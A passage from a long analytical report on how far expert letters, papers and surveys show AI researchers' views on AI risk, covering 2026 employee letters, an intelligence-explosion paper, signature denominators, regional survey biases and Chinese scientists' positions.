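The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and, as quoted in The Decoder, "strong public buy-in". The word "prohibition" makes it sound like the strongest of the five statements, but in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell says it is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a natural reading if consensus can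 be reached, but Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun have disagreed for years about whether there is a problem to solve, so the conditions could also keep the ban in place indefinitely. Signers may have endorsed either a safety requirement or an indefinite ban.

With *Pacing the Frontier*, signers endorse having an option. They agree that there is "a real risk" of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it, and that the US should support work on tools to pace it. None of this requires them to think the tools will ever be used. Their public comments show how much room this leaves:

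- Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.
- Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, says the capacity might never be needed and that building it is urgent anyway.
- Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
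- Leo Gao, another colleague, believes that coordinating to slow down is necessary for survival.

All four work at the same company and signed the same text. The launch-day list also includes Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who issued much starker public warnings six weeks later. Nobody could have worked out either man's position from his signature.

Commentators often overstate the letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7, describes the signers as urging the government to slow AI development. But Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

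*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes the letter to entail that frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research. The signers endorsed a weaker claim, that the companies "believe they could be close". A signer could think the companies are wrong and still want the tools in case they are right.

### The 22-author paper

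The July letter gave its reasoning in only a sentence or two. Some of its signers explained that reasoning at greater length in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published on 28 September 2026 through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

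An *intelligence explosion*, as they use the term, would compress years of AI progress into months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how this could happen. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Once AI systems can do that work, a company can run many copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would help build better systems, which would do better research.

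The evidence cited that this has started to become possible comes mostly from the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Both reports describe how much work AI does, which isn't enough to determine how much faster AI is improving.

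Whether the loop would speed up or fizzle out depends on what the authors call the returns to research effort. Easy discoveries run out, so each further improvement takes more work. On the other hand, each improvement also increases the amount of work the AI systems can do. A simple model shows which effect wins. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, $C$ the total research effort so far, and $r$ the returns to that effort, so that $S = C^r$. If AI does all the research, new effort arrives in proportion to $S$. With suitable units,

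$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C^r \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,C^{\,r-1}$$

The second expression is the growth rate of software quality. As effort accumulates, this rate falls if $r$ is below 1, stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1, and rises if $r$ is above 1.

According to Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), the paper cites central estimates of returns of 1.2 to 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If research becomes fully automated, returns stay roughly in that range and no other bottleneck appears, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. In the simple model above, starting from the same rate of progress, a tenfold speed-up takes nearly three times as long at 1.2 as at 1.9.

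The authors don't think any of this is certain. Sina reports that they see no evidence an explosion has begun, and *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists several things that could prevent one. Chips and electricity can't multiply as fast as software, and training a frontier model can take months. Some research work, such as choosing a direction, is also hard to automate because there is no quick way to tell whether the choice was right. If even a small part of the job stays at human speed, it could slow down everything else.

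They group the dangers into three kinds. The first is that harms arrive faster than society can adapt. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The second is that people lose control of systems whose development they no longer follow closely, which Stan reports could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. The third is that a company or country turns a small lead into a decisive one.

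Their recommendations go well beyond the July letter. They want governments to place auditors inside frontier AI companies, require reports on how much AI research is automated, and prepare emergency plans. Their options for steering an explosion include a limit on how fast capabilities grow, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to pace progress.

For some individuals, co-writing a paper is much better evidence of their views than a signature. Pachocki's support for the July letter didn't show whether he took extinction seriously, but he has now co-written a paper that names it as a possible outcome, though without a probability. A co-author of a 22-person paper has presumably also read the whole text and had a chance to object. Some authors still might not defend every sentence, and they have plenty of room to disagree about the recommendations because they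 offer most of them as examples.

Readers can also judge the paper without trusting its authors. Someone who thinks returns to research are about to drop below 1 can reject the forecast for that reason. But the paper shows even less than a petition does about what the field thinks, because its 22 authors are people who agreed to write about an intelligence explosion. Pachocki, Clark and Song also signed the July letter, so the paper's authors and the letter's signers aren't two separate groups of worried experts.

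### The missing denominator

Some reports cited the 1,171 names on the July letter without indicating how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, counted signers by employer on the evening of 28 July and compared each count with the number of people LinkedIn showed at that company that day.

The last column below adds the deliberately generous assumption that only a quarter of each company's staff do research or closely related technical work and that every signer is one of them.

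| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff | Share if only a quarter of staff count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 8% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 17% |

About 4% of employees had signed, and later signatures make little difference. Even if all 1,324 people on the list by 2 August had worked at these three companies, which they didn't, the share would be only 5%.

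These figures are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who names the company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who have left, and it misses staff without a profile. If the true headcount were half as large, the share would double to about 8%. Some of the people counted under Google DeepMind work elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer on the launch-day list from Google Cloud's media and entertainment business. Trask left out Meta, which had 62 signers at launch. A percentage would be even less informative there, because most of Meta's tens of thousands of employees work on products that have little to do with frontier AI.

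The signers also include people who aren't researchers, such as a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. So the last column of the table is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, at least if a quarter is about right. But the true share among technical staff is probably well above 4%, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. Mowshowitz is surely right that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed.

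It doesn't follow that the other 96% disagree. A name gets onto the list only if the person hears about the letter in time, agrees with it and is willing to sign:

$$\text{share who sign} = \text{share reached} \times \text{share who agree} \times \text{share of those who then sign}$$

Suppose the letter reached 20% of the staff, 80% of them agreed with it and 26% of those signed. Then about 4.2% of the staff signed (0.20 × 0.80 × 0.26). The result would be the same if the letter reached everyone, but only 8% agreed and 52% of those signed. The number of signatures therefore can't show whether most of the staff support the letter or very few do.

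Someone who agrees with a statement can have many reasons not to sign it. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he still worked at Google. He told The New York Times that May that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also had doubts about the policy the letter proposed, but his decision not to sign didn't mean he was unworried about AI.

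Employees may also have legal reasons for silence. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, and the group said "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from speaking out, The Hill reported. Other people dislike petitions, or find the text too weak, as Soares did. Some object to a single phrase. For example, an employee in London might support international tools for pacing AI but see no reason to ask the US government for them.

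Under the right conditions, nearly all of an AI company's staff will sign a letter. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Everyone at the company had heard about the dismissal, and many had a lot of money at stake. The July 2026 letter had neither that publicity nor those financial stakes. The low share of staff who signed it is some evidence that most didn't feel strongly enough to seek it out, but not that they opposed it.

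The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's. They may worry more, since Anthropic attracts people who care about safety. But Google DeepMind's staff may also have felt less free to sign, because Google hadn't endorsed the letter by the launch, while Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. The 9.8% is also a less reliable minimum for support than it looks, because some people sign what their boss has signed without thinking hard about it.

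### How much agreement a list can show

Critics say, with some reason, that these statements make a divided field look united. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" behind the July letter, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed it, was glad that it was "consensus across labs". People at several rival companies did agree, which is unusual. But 4% of the staff of three companies signed, and nobody has asked the others whether they would have, so the letter doesn't show a consensus.

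The signers of the extinction statement are an even smaller sample. Even if all of the first 350 had been on the list of AI authors that University College London used for its survey, they would have made up only about 0.2% of it. News stories that said "AI experts warn of extinction" were accurate about the experts who signed, but readers could easily have thought they meant AI experts in general.

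Defenders can reply that the organisers had a more modest aim. Hendrycks told The New York Times that many people, even in AI, wrongly believed that only a handful of "doomers" were worried, when many researchers had expressed concern in private. A list of signatures can refute that belief without showing what share of researchers agree. A few hundred signers, including two of the three 2018 Turing laureates and the heads of the leading companies, are enough to show that the worry isn't confined to cranks.

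This reply is right, but it supports only the modest claim, and it implies that each new list of names adds less. By the end of May 2023, nobody could reasonably say that no serious researcher feared extinction from AI, and another thousand names wouldn't have made that any clearer. The July letter was still informative because it showed that senior staff at competing companies, including people who train the models, would publicly ask for outside help in controlling the pace of their own work.

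The objections that The Next Web collected after the letter's release mostly don't address how many employees agree with it. One critic questioned whether a slowdown would work, asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Two other objections concerned the signers' sincerity. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop" if they were worried, and some critics suspected a ploy to keep out smaller competitors.

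The obvious remedy is to poll a random sample on the same words and let people disagree. Pollsters have done this with the extinction statement among US voters and Harvard undergraduates. No such poll of staff at frontier AI companies appears to have been published. Any of these companies could run one anonymously in a week, using a version of the July text and letting respondents say that it goes too far or not far enough. If Anthropic asked 500 randomly chosen employees and most of them answered, the result would show more about opinion at the company than the 546 signatures do.

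## Where AI researchers are and how their answers differ by region

Most researchers whose views on AI risk make international news work in North America or Europe, but Asia produces more AI papers than either. If researchers in different regions see the risk differently, a survey's result depends partly on where its respondents come from.

### What counts as a researcher's country

Counts of top AI researchers often start with authors at NeurIPS, perhaps the field's leading conference, which accepts about one paper in five. The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker sorts a sample of these authors by country. In the 2022 sample, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the US, but more worked in the US (42%) than in China (28%), as MIT Technology Review (2024) reported. Which country leads therefore depends on whether researchers are counted by where they studied or where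 they work.

Researchers may have been born in a different country from where they studied or where they work. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was born in Russia, took his first degree in Canada and runs a company in the US. MacroPolo (2019), the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that 59% of Chinese-born researchers who published upper-tier AI papers worked at US institutions and 33% at Chinese ones.

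The Carnegie Endowment (2025) went back to the tracker's original sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 to see whether Chinese researchers had left the US as its relations with China worsened. Of the 100 who were at US universities or companies in 2019, 87 still were, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere.

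That result covers people who had settled in the US by 2019, and newer graduates may choose differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on the field, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures come from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent outside China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the US.

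The table shows how far the ranking depends on the measure. A dash means that no figure is given.

| What is counted | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% | 5% |
| NeurIPS authors by employer, 2022 | 42% | 28% | – |
| AI papers in English, 2024 | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 4 |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 | – |
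| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | Not covered | 50,460 |

The shares of papers look low because the country is unknown for 39% of them. If those papers were distributed in the same proportions as the rest, China would have about 29%, and India and the US about 12% each. The count also leaves out non-English papers, which probably makes China's share too small.

India's second place in the last row comes from a ranking of AI authors and inventors that doesn't include China (ThePrint, 2026). Only 18.5% of the people counted for India have a PhD, compared with 51% in the UK and 42% in the US. If the ranking counted only people with PhDs, India would drop to fifth, behind the US, the UK, Germany and Canada.

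For a survey about risk, the best measure of a researcher's region depends on what shapes their views. Employer is the most useful if views come from the systems people work on or the colleagues they talk to, while first degree or birthplace is more useful if views come from the culture and schooling they grew up with.

### Whose answers the surveys contain

The main surveys record region differently. ESPAI, the recurring survey of conference authors, groups people by where they earned their first degree. The UCL survey, which asked respondents for their single greatest worry, recorded the country where they worked. For comparison, the last row below shows where AI papers come from, excluding those of unknown origin.

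| Survey | How it assigns a region | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | First degree | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | First degree | 26% | 31% | 39% |
| UCL, 2024 | Country of work | At least 25% | At least 40% | At least 10% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Region the expert gave | 43% | 36% | 8% |
| AI papers, 2024 | Authors' institutions | 13% | 22% | 55% |

The 2023 ESPAI row covers the 1,609 people in the survey's regional breakdown of HLMI forecasts. The UCL figures are minimums because O'Donovan and colleagues published shares only for some countries and groups of countries. The 25% for North America counts only the US, and the 10% for Asia counts only China and India, which together supplied 60% of the respondents from low- and middle-income countries.

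The Delphi study has the widest gap in regional representation. Saeri and colleagues describe their 272 participants as international experts, but among those who gave a region, about ten were in North America or Europe for every one in Asia. They sought people who know about AI risk, and those specialists may well be concentrated in North America and Europe. If so, the panel could represent specialists fairly but still be a poor guide to what AI researchers worldwide think.

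Paper counts are an imperfect measure of where AI researchers are, since one person can write twenty papers and many papers have little to do with advanced AI. The figure for Asia also includes Australia and the Pacific. Still, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap between 8% and 55%.

ESPAI's much higher figure for Asia, 39%, is based on where respondents studied, not where they work. A Tsinghua University graduate who now works at OpenAI counts as Asian in ESPAI and as American in the UCL survey. This probably applies to many of ESPAI's respondents, since 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA. ESPAI may therefore include far fewer people who live in Asia than the table suggests.

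Forecasting panels are too small to divide by region. The tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. If 8% of those 59 experts were in Asia, the same share as in the Delphi study, that would be about five people.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

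The clearest regional difference is in forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first ESPAI, from 2016. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap was slightly wider between China (28 years) and the US (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents.

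Differences in age or status don't seem to explain this. The team fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's forecast, taking into account their gender, citations, years in the field and the format of the question. Compared with people educated in Asia, those educated in North America had a coefficient of 1.05. Because the forecasts are in logarithms, this means their expected wait was longer by a factor of

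$$e^{1.05} \approx 2.9$$

The coefficient for Europe was 0.52, so the expected wait was about 1.7 times as long as for Asia. Citations and seniority had no clear effect.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The survey also asked when machines could take over particular jobs, and the team published each region's median estimates in years from 2016.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
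|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Researchers from different regions gave nearly the same forecasts for when truck driving would be automated. For AI research, the job they knew best, Europeans expected automation soonest. Asian and North American researchers both expected it to take more than a century, and their forecasts differed by only 15 years.

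The answers from Asia are also hard to reconcile with each other. They imply that machines will do every task better than people within 30 years but will not be able to do an AI researcher's work for 109 years. North Americans' answers were inconsistent in the same way, but less so. The 30-year figure may partly reflect how people in Asia understood "every task", so it is weak evidence that they expected AI to transform the world four decades sooner than North Americans did.

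By 2023 the gap seems to have narrowed. Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. This figure is not quite comparable with the 2016 gap of 44 years, which was between Asia and North America only. Europeans' forecasts in 2016 fell between the two, so including them would make any gap look smaller. Forecasts in general had also moved closer to the present, which leaves less room for a difference of decades.

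### Whether researchers educated in Asia are more worried

In 2023, respondents educated in Asia gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The medians for North America and Europe were both 5%. This difference does not necessarily mean that Asian researchers are twice as worried.

The question about HLMI's overall long-run impact points to a different conclusion. These were the median answers:

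| Outcome | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

On this question, the two groups gave the same median probability to the worst outcome, and those educated in Asia were more hopeful about everything else. Perhaps those educated in Asia gave more weight to "disempowerment", which appears in the extinction questions but not in this one. Or the extinction result could exaggerate a small difference, because many answers cluster at 5% and 10%.

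Believing that HLMI is close could also make both very good and very bad outcomes seem more likely. That would fit the higher figures for extinction and for extremely good outcomes, but not the identical 5% for extremely bad ones.

The results also don't show whether the regional difference comes from growing up in Asia or from working there. Grace and colleagues warned in their paper on the 2016 survey that where respondents took their first degree was only a stand-in for country of origin, and that many of their Asian respondents studied or worked elsewhere. A survey could separate the two by asking where respondents took their first degree and where they work now. If graduates of Chinese universities who work in California answered like their American colleagues, where people work would probably matter more than where they studied.

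The category "Asia" groups researchers from China, India, Japan and South Korea, and an average across them might not describe any one of these countries.

### How far under-representation could shift a result

People in Asia responded to the 2023 ESPAI at 84% of the overall rate. Grace and colleagues describe this group as "people in Asia", while AI Impacts describes it as people who did their undergraduate degree there. The example below uses the AI Impacts description because the survey reports answers by where respondents did their undergraduate degree.

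Researchers educated in Asia made up 39% of the respondents. If they answered at only 84% of the overall rate, they must have been a larger share of the people invited:

$$\frac{0.39}{0.84} \approx 0.46$$

To see how this affects a result, suppose that 60% of researchers educated in Asia and 40% of the rest put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. These percentages are invented, but they fit the published medians of 10% and 5%.

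| First degree | Share of respondents | Share of people invited | Give at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 61% | 54% | 40% |

Among respondents, the share who give at least 10% is 0.39 × 60% + 0.61 × 40%, or 47.8%. That is close to the 47% in the real survey's general extinction question. With the weights for everyone invited, it is 0.46 × 60% + 0.54 × 40%, or 49.2%. The correction is therefore 1.4 percentage points. It can also be worked out directly by multiplying the change in Asia's share by the difference between the groups:

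$$(0.46 - 0.39) \times (60 - 40) = 1.4$$

Even if every researcher educated in Asia gave at least 10% and nobody else did, correcting for region would change the result by only 7 points. A similar calculation for HLMI would make the expected date less than a year earlier. AI Impacts argues that an unbiased survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky". Correcting for region would probably move the results in that direction, but only slightly.

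A small correction can still change the median a lot. If 49% of respondents had estimated the risk at 10% or more, adding 1.4 points would raise that share above half, and the median would rise from about 5% to 10%. News reports could then say that the estimated risk had doubled.

Whom a survey invites can affect its results much more than who replies. Suppose 8% of a survey's respondents were from Asia, as in the Delphi study, and they all gave the same invented answers as in the first example. Then 41.6% of respondents would give at least 10%. If Asia's true share of the field is 46%, the figure should be 49.2%. The error is 7.6 points, more than five times as large as in the first example.

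Reweighting assumes that the people in Asia who didn't reply think like those who did. It also can't add anyone who was never invited, such as researchers who publish only in Chinese or Japanese journals.

### Researchers in Europe, India and Japan

In 2023, the median answer about extinction was 5% among both European and North American researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also found no substantial differences on any major issue between researchers in the UK and the rest of their sample. The similarity between Europe and North America is somewhat surprising, because fewer Europeans have first-hand experience of building the most capable systems. Only two of the notable AI models released in 2025 came from Europe, compared with 50 from the US.

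Much less is known about researchers in India. They are a large group by most counts, but ESPAI's published results include them under Asia. The UCL survey reached roughly 100 people who work in India, judging by its figures for low- and middle-income countries. Across the whole sample, 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry. At that rate, three or four of the respondents in India would have done so, too few to tell whether the country is typical.

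Even the data on how many AI researchers Japan has are poor. Stanford HAI's figures, which come from Zeki, show 6,280 AI authors and inventors in Japan, slightly fewer than in Singapore, although Japan has about twenty times as many people. Zeki identifies people from public AI work, such as papers and models, and may miss those who publish mainly in Japanese. A survey that finds respondents through English-language papers would have a similar problem. The UCL survey was available only in English.

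No survey appears to have published separate extinction estimates for AI researchers in India or Japan, so claims about what researchers in either country think of existential risk are based on the views of a few prominent individuals.

### Africa, Latin America and the harms already happening

Surveys provide even less evidence about researchers in Africa and Latin America. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.8% of the AI papers that Stanford HAI counted in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean produced 1.2%. In ESPAI's 2023 breakdown of HLMI forecasts, only 72 of 1,609 people had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. The UCL survey included only about 290 people from 45 low- and middle-income countries other than China and India, an average of six per country.

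The best-known argument on behalf of these regions is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing there. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a version of this argument in March 2023. In a reply to the letter calling for a six-month pause, she and three co-authors said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

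Some of this harm falls on poorer countries in particular. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its systems to recognise such material. A system that works badly in African languages, or that learns from American data what a normal loan applicant looks like, can also hurt people who had no part in designing it.

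Latin American researchers raised related concerns in March 2023 at Khipu, a regional AI conference in Uruguay. Many of them signed the Montevideo Declaration, asking that AI systems respect human rights and cultural differences and not deepen inequality.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) brings together academic criticism that assessments of AI risk tend to rely on experts from rich countries, who can miss dangers outside their own experience. For a broader view, the researchers analyzed English-language news from 27 countries published between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of harm from about 16,000 articles, and then sorted the descriptions into six categories. Social harms were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental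 risks.

This suggests that talk of extinction hasn't displaced news coverage of other harms. But it shows what journalists cover, not what researchers believe, and English-language newspapers aren't representative of the press in many of these countries.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about present harms. They showed different news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

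Their result counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't count against a stronger version, which is about money, summit agendas and officials' time. These are limited, and the people who decide how to use them mostly live in rich countries. A headline experiment can't show whether warnings of extinction have taken these resources from other problems. That would require evidence about budgets. The argument also has no bearing on how likely extinction is. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, could think that the risk is 10% and still want the next grant to go to speech recognition in Swahili.

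### How the International AI Safety Report handles the problem

The International AI Safety Report avoids some of these gaps by asking governments to choose experts. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each had one seat, as did China, India and Japan.

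This gives small research communities a voice they would not have in a random sample. It also overrepresents some regions, since sub-Saharan Africa had about a tenth of the countries' seats but produces around 1% of AI papers. Not all the nominees are researchers. India chose Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, while Singapore chose Denise Wong, an official at its media and technology regulator.

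The writing team under Yoshua Bengio had full control of the text, so a nominee's name in the report shows only that the person had a chance to object. Nominating someone doesn't commit a government to the conclusions either. The report also avoids recommending particular policies, one of the main things countries would argue about.

Still, the text shows that people nominated by rival governments took part in describing the same evidence, including the evidence on losing control of AI. Any of those governments could have refused to take part or objected in public if it had considered the subject absurd. Their participation suggests that the subject has become a normal one for official scientific advice, well beyond the US and Europe.

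It shows much less about how likely the nominees think a catastrophe is. The first edition said that expert opinion on loss of control varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, others likely, and a third group saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The report didn't say how many experts held each view or where they worked. A panel could have accepted that description whether nearly all its members dismissed the danger or nearly all feared it.

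## What researchers in China say

By some measures, China has trained more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country. But nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers working in China how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The evidence consists of an interview, a few old surveys and public statements by well-known scientists. The Chinese government has also published a good deal about AI risk, but its positions aren't a summary of researchers' views.

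### One professor's impression

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including one professor from China, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The professor had brought up intelligence explosions on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and found that people there thought one was impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make some money.

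This is one person's account of reactions on a site that anyone can use. Field and colleagues call their comparisons between countries speculative, and they heard about similar scepticism in Germany and the UK, so Silicon Valley may be the exception. The professor doesn't seem to share the scepticism, and expects companies to try to remove people from AI research "by all means" once humans become the bottleneck.

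### Three surveys, none of them recent

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has led two surveys on the subject. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021. They defined strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every respect. Of the respondents, 68% said it poses existential risks to humans, but 77% said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% (68 + 77 − 100) said both.

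Zeng and Sun spread the questionnaire partly through posts and group chats on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Only 29% of respondents, about 300 people, worked in AI, so the 68% is not an estimate for AI researchers. Respondents who worked in AI were less likely than the others to see an existential risk, though Zeng and Sun don't say by how much. They also invited 63 experts with honours from Chinese AI and computing societies. Of these experts, 72% saw an existential risk, at least as high a share as among everybody else.

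This yes-or-no question can't show how large people think the risk is, and neither can the 2022 question to language researchers about whether a catastrophe is plausible.

The second survey followed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) covers 566 anonymous responses that Zeng's team had collected by 4 April. About 33% of respondents supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% didn't think it would work. Opposition was highest among people who worked on large models, at 46%.

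About 91% of the same respondents said that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on large models. These percentages would fit a group of just 70 large-model workers, of whom 32 opposed the pause and 57 wanted the framework. The framework question is also easy to agree with, because it mentions no particular rule or downside. A researcher could say yes out of concern about biased software or leaked data without ever having thought about extinction.

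The third survey, Corvino and Li's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), covered 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. According to their summary for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, the students ranked AI lowest among the possible existential threats to humanity. Among dangers from AI specifically, they ranked existential risk third, behind surveillance and misinformation. The two rankings are compatible because someone can think extinction is among the worst things AI might cause and still expect nuclear war to cause it sooner.

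In the same survey, 49% of the students worried little or not at all about AI, while 31% were concerned. Corvino and Li see a resemblance to US adults, 72% of whom worried little or not at all when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them the same question. But by those figures, the Chinese students were considerably more worried than the Americans. The gap doesn't show much about nationality, because students at two elite universities aren't comparable to a country's adult population, but it does mean that the survey isn't proof that China is unusually calm.

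All three surveys predate the autonomous agents of 2026, and none drew a random sample of AI researchers. ESPAI's median of 10% for respondents educated in Asia is more recent than two of these surveys and comes from a better sampling frame, but it isn't specific to China.

### What individual scientists have said

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, is the most prominent scientist in China to have warned of extinction. *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) reports that he said in July 2024 that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The article also lists Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, among those who think AI may threaten the human race. Zhang, a computer scientist and former president of Baidu, signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. Xue studies public policy and chairs a national expert committee on AI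 governance, so he is a better authority on policy discussions among officials than on the technical risks.

Zeng has been the most outspoken. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), an interview about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. The interview identifies Zeng as head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance and as an academy researcher. A month later China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline and a note that the views don't necessarily represent the paper's.

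Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a more moderate position, and his lab builds large models itself. In 2024 he proposed the "45-degree law", under which AI capability and safety should advance equally, along the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. Zhou thinks capability has run ahead of safety. One can agree with him without believing that the gap could end in extinction.

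Some Chinese scientists raised the issue at home before the international warnings began. In a 2018 essay for the China Computer Federation, Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University argued that researchers shouldn't work on strong AI even if it proves possible. In 2021, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, two of the country's best-known computer scientists, co-wrote a Chinese-language paper on the safety risks of strong AI and technical ways to deal with them.

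Some prominent voices take the other side. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has compared the importance of developing general AI to that of China's nuclear weapons and satellite programme. That is an argument for speed, and he could hold it while thinking the technology dangerous. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a Party theory magazine, disputes the danger more directly. He describes AI as a production tool that extends human intelligence but has no consciousness or values of its own, and he attributes panic about machines replacing people to a poor understanding of the technology. He doesn't address Geoffrey Hinton's argument about subgoals, which requires only that a system pursue its task effectively, not that it be conscious.

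### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

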